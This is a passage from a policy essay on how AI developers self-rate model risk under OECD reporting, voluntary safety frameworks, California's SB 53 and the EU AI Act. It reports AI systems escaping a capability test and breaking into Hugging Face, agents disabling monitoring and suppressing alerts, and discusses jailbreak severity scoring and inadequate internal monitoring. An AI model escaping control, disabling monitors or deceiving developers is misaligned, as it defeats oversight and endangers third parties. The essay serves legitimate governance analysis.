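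The OECD concluded from the same material that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). That may be true, but the evidence is the companies' descriptions of themselves, and large companies have more staff to write them.

Companies must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits OECD staff's checks to whether the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting material, but it does not assess the substance of a report. It can remove a company from its public list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report, but it doesn't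 look for such cases itself.

### Who answers and who stays silent

When the OECD launched the questionnaire, 13 companies promised to take part, as listed in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All 13 did, although Amazon's report appeared only in October 2025, more than six months after the first deadline. Keeping them has been harder. Companies are supposed to report every year, but by late November 2026 the OECD register had no second report from Amazon, SoftBank or the Japanese developer Preferred Networks. (Google probably renewed. The register has a 2026 entry from an American company whose name is blank, and a similar blank in 2025 was Google's.)

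The total still rose, from 25 reports in the first round to 35 in the second, because 19 organisations joined. The new participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo, but only one well-known developer of large models, Cohere. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never answered. Neither has any Chinese company, though the rules on eligible countries may explain that.

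Nothing happens to a company that stays silent. In the theory of unravelling, silence harms a company because its audience assumes the worst, but the audience must first notice the silence. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and about half had heard of the questionnaire without knowing it in detail. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop it, fewer than half had submitted a report.

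### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and responding to what they found. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with a published policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. At least eight of the 20 had published none after 19 months. This is still a better result than the OECD's among the developers that matter most here, since six of the 12 have never answered its questionnaire.

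However, publishing a policy is a low bar, because a company can identify a risk without setting a threshold for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every Forum member has published a policy that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member but has not set a threshold for those threats.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly build these policies into reporting requirements. This makes the content of the policies more important. If a policy doesn't define how much risk the company will tolerate, an outsider can learn which tier a model is in but not how much danger the company accepts by releasing it.

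The companies that set thresholds chose different dangers. Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation, which isn't among OpenAI's three rated categories. OpenAI has put nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group for further research, while Google DeepMind includes them in its misuse thresholds, according to *Risk Identification* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A model that could help people build a radiological weapon might therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but get no formal rating for that danger at OpenAI.

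### Counting the results that companies publish

A researcher can skip the promises and count published test results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, did this for nine leading Chinese developers and 857 models that they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports the findings:

| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
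| Safety result tied to a named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model, including tests of toxicity, privacy or how often the model refuses requests. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. This definition is generous for a regulator interested in risk tiers, because a toxicity score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a leading text model covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

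The 3.6% figure is easy to misuse because the total almost certainly includes many small models and variants that few developers anywhere would test separately. The nine companies released about 95 models each on average. The total also includes models from as early as 2021, before any company had a safety framework. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports for some of their major launches, but a fair comparison would include their minor releases or restrict both groups to their leading models. The figure counts only what companies published, and some may have tested in private.

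The Chinese government has also required less. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, invited companies to register models for voluntary safety tests in the summer of 2026 and planned to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

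### Grading the quality of testing

Counting evaluations gives a careful trial the same weight as a quick benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to measure quality instead. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. For risk assessment, one of the six, the experts considered tests of dangerous capabilities, the effort put into elicitation, trials with human participants, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Each expert decided how to weight these. The institute published the average grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell where the experts disagreed.

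| Developer | Answered the OECD | Full safety framework published | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025, 2026 | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2025, 2026 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2025, probably 2026 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | No | Yes | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D− |
| Z.ai | No | No | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
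| Mistral | No | No | F | F |

The three developers that answered the OECD have the three best grades for risk assessment, which fits the idea that companies stay silent when they have little good to report. But the pattern is partly circular, because the experts could grade only what they could see. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would also get a poor grade.

A company can get a good grade without keeping its promises or rating its models correctly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Weeks after the cutoff for evidence, its models escaped from one of its capability tests and broke into Hugging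 Face. None of the six indicators covers whether a company can run a dangerous test safely or whether it puts the model in the right tier afterwards.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for a narrower problem, the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Jailbreak Rating Framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the Forum modelled it on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

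| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

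The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for that rating.

Without that limit, adding the scores would give misleading ratings. One jailbreak might be something anyone can find and use for several kinds of attack, but only get a model to do what free tools already do. It would score 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 9. Another might give an attacker the model's full hacking ability, but only for one kind of attack and only after an expert has spent heavily to find it. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, it would total 5, even though only this jailbreak gives attackers anything new. The ceiling limits the first jailbreak's rating, and the floor keeps the second from looking trivial just because it is hard to find.

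A jailbreak can have a capability gain of 0 and still be harmful. Tom's Hardware gives the example of getting a model to flood a website with traffic until the site goes offline. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak adds no capability unless it produces a stronger attack than they could buy. The Forum leaves such cases to ordinary security practice.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, but it makes grades hard to compare over time. A jailbreak from 2026 might score 2 for capability gain because it gets a model to write attacks beyond any freely available tool. If a free model can write the same attacks by 2028, the jailbreak will then score 0. A regulator might see fewer critical ratings in 2028 and conclude that safeguards had improved, when dangerous tools had become common. One solution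 would be to rescore a fixed set of old jailbreaks each year and publish the baseline behind every grade.

Other scales have a similar weakness. MLCommons, an industry group, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The grades are generally relative to a reference built from two small, freely available models, so a chatbot that hadn't changed could get a lower grade if MLCommons updated the reference with safer models.

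The Forum's scale has one advantage over capability tiers: an outsider who finds a jailbreak can score it on most components without the developer's help. The exception is capability gain, the most important component. To give it a 3, a tester has to know what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer has a version without them. Developers also influenced the scale itself. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and the proposal closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published when it brought back Claude Fable 5. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

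### Why better forms may attract fewer volunteers

The Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) explains that formal reporting follows separate principles of comparability, faithful representation and verifiability. A common form helps with comparability. The OECD's tick boxes will make it easier to count how many companies have capability thresholds, and if the Forum's scale catches on, someone would notice if two developers described the same jailbreak as "minor" and "severe".

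Companies can give inaccurate answers in either format. Ticking a box takes as little effort as writing a vague paragraph, and a score from 0 to 3 is only as reliable as the tests used to produce it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and what the auditor found. Readers could then check the company's claims against the auditor's findings, but auditors would need access to the developer's evidence.

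A more demanding form could also drive companies away. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed participants in the OECD's first round met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Bogen and colleagues also expect some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. If the OECD asked for the tier of every model and the evidence behind it, the developers with the weakest evidence would have the most reason to stop answering, and they could do so because the scheme is voluntary. California and the European Union have made reporting mandatory for some developers.

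## California's law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and be truthful about whether they do. Each developer still chooses its own risk tiers and decides which tier each of its models belongs in. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute depended on the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written.

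SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He then asked experts for a policy, and SB 53 follows their report. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

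### What the statute requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers covered by the law must report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, but they do not need a framework or a risk assessment.

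A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. Another is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law allows tiers but doesn't require them. No state agency approves the thresholds.

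California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for much larger harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California's law and still fall below OpenAI's High threshold.

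A company may change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law does not prohibit a weaker version.

The state learns about ratings in two ways. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outside evaluators' role. A system card can serve as this report. A model used only inside the company doesn't need one, but a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot request them.

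Confidentiality should make companies more willing to share awkward findings, but they can only summarize assessments they have done. The law partly addresses this by requiring each company to explain in its framework how it assesses the risk of internal use, and then to follow that framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Because ratings depend so much on judgement, this exemption probably protects many self-serving ratings as well as honest mistakes. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years, so later investigators should still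 be able to find it.

The whistleblower rules may be a better check on under-rating. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, who know which tests the company skipped and how hard the testers tried. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

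A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a dispute about the wording of an OpenAI document could become a question of California law. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

### Safeguards that OpenAI did not have ready

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High for cybersecurity, a first for the company. The model met the thresholds OpenAI had set on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real flaws, and long attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

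OpenAI considered these passes necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the planned, multi-stage attacks that the company Irregular tested it on. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Sam Altman left out this caveat when he announced on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

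OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length. It had less evidence of the safeguards that a High rating requires against the model's own misbehaviour in heavy internal use, such as sabotaging research or escaping. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it didn't check the model's actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal report on internal safeguards.

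According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project concluded that OpenAI broke SB 53 by skipping the misalignment safeguards that came with the High rating it had given GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and OpenAI's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that it lacked this ability.

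OpenAI had already made this argument in a note in the system card. It admitted that the existing wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed the safeguards, and it promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode has a stake in the law, since a California Legislature analysis lists it among the bill's sources. Two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same view, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case. Although OpenAI knows best what it meant, outsiders can rely only on what it publishes, and it announced its reading on the day of the release that depended on it.

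Even on OpenAI's reading, the case for an exemption was weak. The company had no robust test of long-range autonomy and no threshold for it, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. In the same system card, it wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project also said that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence makes it hard to be confident that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, though it doesn't prove that the model had it.

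OpenAI read its framework as requiring certain safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, but it used a different standard of proof for each. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, and that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. As a result, OpenAI had to use safeguards that it had spent months preparing, but not the ones that it did not yet have. If it had also assumed long-range autonomy unless it could rule that out, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the missing safeguards.

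### What the law could do about it

A court would have to decide what the framework required. The good-faith exemption would help OpenAI only against a charge of making misleading statements. The statute has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would still be a violation, although the court could treat it as less severe. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading, but that rule applies to the statute and not to OpenAI's framework.

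It isn't always clear which document the law binds a company to, either. Nolan wrote in February that OpenAI's safety commitments had become legally binding in California, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. By then OpenAI had adopted a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. Anthropic had adopted a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If the state can enforce only the thinner document, the more detailed one remains voluntary. A company that lied about following the detailed one could still be breaking the law, because the ban on false statements covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

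The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models spent days breaking into Hugging Face. According to Nolan, the Midas Project's founder said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. After the break-in, OpenAI could not easily have repeated its February defence.

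Attorney General Rob Bonta did act on that incident. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of the month (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His office also complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with him and will continue to, the Associated Press reported.

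IBTimes UK describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and a request for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Four hundred such penalties would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta also wants a court order making OpenAI test its models safely and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The older, more general laws may therefore be more useful to a prosecutor who wants to change how a company tests its models.

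### How much the fine deters

A fine deters a company when the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a figure Anthropic was reportedly approaching when Gallagher wrote. That is about $55 million a day. If following the framework would delay a release, and each day of delay permanently lost the company 2% of that day's revenue, one day would cost about $1.1 million, slightly more than the maximum fine for one violation.

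This assumes that the lost revenue would all have been profit, that the company is certain to pay the full $1 million, and that the state proves a single violation. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has published what a delay of GPT-5.3-Codex would have cost. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the fine.

| Assumption | Delay that costs as much as the fine |
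|---|---|
| As above | about 22 hours |
| Only half of the lost revenue would have been profit | about 44 hours |
| Most customers wait, so the loss is only 0.2% of revenue | about 9 days |
| The state proves five violations and gets the maximum for each | about 4½ days |
| The company has a 10% chance of paying the fine | about 2 hours |

Building missing safeguards could easily take longer than any of these delays. OpenAI's internal monitoring had been running for five months when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and the company still did not consider it adequate. On these assumptions, a developer that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine.

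The result could change if courts counted every day of non-compliance as a separate violation, which the statute neither requires nor rules out. The maximum fine would then grow by $1 million a day, nearly matching the delay's cost of $1.1 million a day. A company also has other reasons to comply. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal records, and a finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could deter customers and investors.

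OpenAI described the inadequate monitoring in its own system card, so detecting it was not a problem. SB 53 deserves some credit for that if its publication requirement makes such admissions more common. A developer could still doubt whether the state would sue over a disputed interpretation, and whether it would win.

### Why the Hugging Face breach probably fell below the reporting threshold

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident, and the July intrusion doesn't clearly match any of them.

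| Kind of incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known theft of weights, and no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as far as anyone has reported |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
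| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. OpenAI's models got around its controls, and their success against another company's defences suggests they were more dangerous than OpenAI had assumed. But exploiting an unknown software flaw is not obviously deception. OpenAI could also argue that the exception for tests applies, since it had asked the models to hack. The state could reply that the test was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls.

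A discovery that OpenAI reported in October may fit better. Agents the company used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' account of the lawsuit. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one for either event. Cal OES will publish anonymized totals starting in 2027.

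CalMatters says the law sets a high bar for reporting. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, which suggests that his administration doubted that the existing definition covered them.

The definition also doesn't cover a change in a model's risk tier, so a developer that decides its unreleased model has reached the top of its scale doesn't have to notify the state within 15 days. Cal OES would find out from the next summary of internal-use risk, but only if the company had assessed that risk and thought the rating belonged in the summary.

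### The argument over company-written scales

The main argument for letting companies write the scale is that officials know too little to write a good one. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by relying on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and later laws can build on what everyone has learned.

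Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, has argued that the law benefits from not being prescriptive, because policymakers cannot yet define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards. A fixed rule from 2024 might well have specified tests that every leading model now passes. OpenAI's framework let the company replace its easiest hacking tests with harder ones and rate GPT-5.3-Codex on the new set.

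Verification is the weak part of "trust but verify." SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or order a new rating, and it entitles Cal OES only to summaries, not full results. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but acknowledge that California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Few people have the expertise to verify ratings, and the companies compete to hire them. Since finishing their work on the report, one of the writers has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic. Ball has joined OpenAI.

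Critics mainly object that the law rewards companies for promising little. A developer with 20 specific commitments in its framework and a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year would have a 64% chance of at least one violation. A rival with four commitments and equally careful staff would have a 19% chance. The first company is probably safer, but the law exposes it to more lawsuits. Higher fines would deter violations better but would also give companies more reason to delete commitments, unless the law required a minimum set of them.

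Developers that write their own rules also face pressure to under-rate their models' risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Economic theory predicts this incentive, but people who work at developers rarely confirm it.

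Gallagher gives two examples of companies deciding when their own rules applied. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. The framework barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than half of the time on one benchmark. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark, and said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

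In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the previous model. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to the existing ones for the older model, and later said it had also done additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that the reasoning mode had already been running on that model. SB 53 doesn't prevent such disputes, because it lets each developer decide in its framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

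Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but lets the developers decide what the frameworks contain.

### A baseline set by the state

On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Newsom released recommendations that would end California's reliance on company-written standards. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain a verified way to shut down their models, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

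This goes further in some respects than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom has suggested a special session to pass it. California has already passed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but those laws don't require companies to use them.

A baseline would weaken the incentive to promise little, because no company could go below it. But the state would then need technical expertise, and it trusted companies in the first place because it lacked that expertise. One possible answer is a system of regulatory markets, proposed by Gillian Hadfield, one of four experts who advised on the recommendations, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods. Gallagher compares this to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal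 regulator's supervision and companies don't write the standards for their own audits.

Newsom's announcement does not specify whether the baseline would include capability thresholds or only rules about process. A rule requiring every developer to set thresholds and have them independently tested would still let the developer decide how to word them. A standard could have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex only if it had defined long-range autonomy and specified a reliable test for it, and OpenAI did not have such a test.

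## The European Union's model reports and self-classification

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two ways of getting companies to rate their own products, and it lets officials overrule some of those ratings. A company that trains a very large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must treat it as carrying "systemic risk" unless it convinces the European Commission, the EU's executive, otherwise. A company that sells an AI system for a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, may itself decide that the system is not high-risk, as long as it writes down why. The Act calls both kinds of company "providers".

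### A presumption above 10²⁵ operations

The classification rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has them. This threshold is a tenth of California's. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the European threshold.

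The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it becomes harder to meet as they improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In 2023, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations was probably among the strongest in the world. By late 2026, a model trained with that much compute can be far behind the leaders, so the presumption covers more and more models that don't meet the definition. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and must do so when necessary.

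A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters because a cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second can cross the threshold in less than 12 days. Companies reserve their computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so they usually know before training starts that a model will cross it. Notification partly solves a problem from the theory of disclosure, that a regulator can't hold a company's silence against it if the regulator has never heard of the model. Notification may not help with a prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, since the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market.

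A provider that disagrees with the presumption can send its arguments along with the notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Commission guidelines from July 2025 add that the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to the Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So a provider probably can't avoid the classification by pointing to good safeguards. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the category.

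This is a rule-out standard, and an official decides whether the provider has met it. It gives a provider that wants to leave the tier a reason to test its model. But the provider still runs those tests, so the Commission would have to examine how hard the testers tried or run its own tests.

Officials can also put a model into the category when its training compute is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria they consider, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a decision by sending a formal alert to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models (European Commission, *Article 90*). A provider that wants the decision reversed must wait six months and bring new reasons.

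### Tiers that the provider writes and the AI Office reads

The provider of a model in this category has to find out how dangerous the model is, which the classification itself does not establish. The provider's duties include assessing and mitigating risks and reporting incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, as they recount in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. The Code's safety and security chapter adopts much of what companies were already doing and makes it more uniform.

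A signatory to the Code must have a safety framework and identify the systemic risks of its model. For each risk, it defines its own tiers. These must be measurable and describe capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The signatory may use a criterion other than tiers for some risks, but it must use tiers for the four that the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

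These rules fill some of the gaps between company scales. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't rate manipulation, but the European rules require both companies to have tiers for both dangers. The rules also require a tier that hasn't been reached, so OpenAI seems to need a new one for cyber. Astra has already reached Critical, the top of the three cyber tiers in the framework OpenAI wrote for European and Californian law. Without a fourth tier, that scale can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

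The signatory also writes the acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the signatory commits to basing its decisions about developing, selling and using the model on whether the risk meets these criteria. The Code does not set an acceptable number of expected deaths or a maximum probability of disaster, so a company can comply with lenient criteria if it can justify them to the AI Office.

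When applying its criteria, the company has to add a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose its upper cyber tier starts at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and better prompting has typically added 15 points in the six months after a release. A model that scores 38% today could reach 53% before the next scheduled update. A 15-point margin would put the model in the upper tier now, while a 5-point margin would leave it in the lower one. The Code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't set its size, so the AI Office has to argue about it case by case.

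The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. The forecast is useful because the company writes it before it knows what is at stake in a particular launch. If it expected to reach a tier by spring but rates a much stronger model below that tier in summer, officials can ask why. The check is far from perfect, since the same company makes the forecast and decides whether it came true.

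The Code also has a rule about inconclusive evidence, though it applies to methods. Under the principles in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless it has "conclusively ruled out" the risk with simpler ones. A developer of a clearly weak model can therefore save money, while one whose model is near a threshold can't rely on a cheap benchmark alone. The Code exempts a model from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, because stealing it would gain a thief little.

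Both the provider's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. Outside testing is not required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### The Model Report

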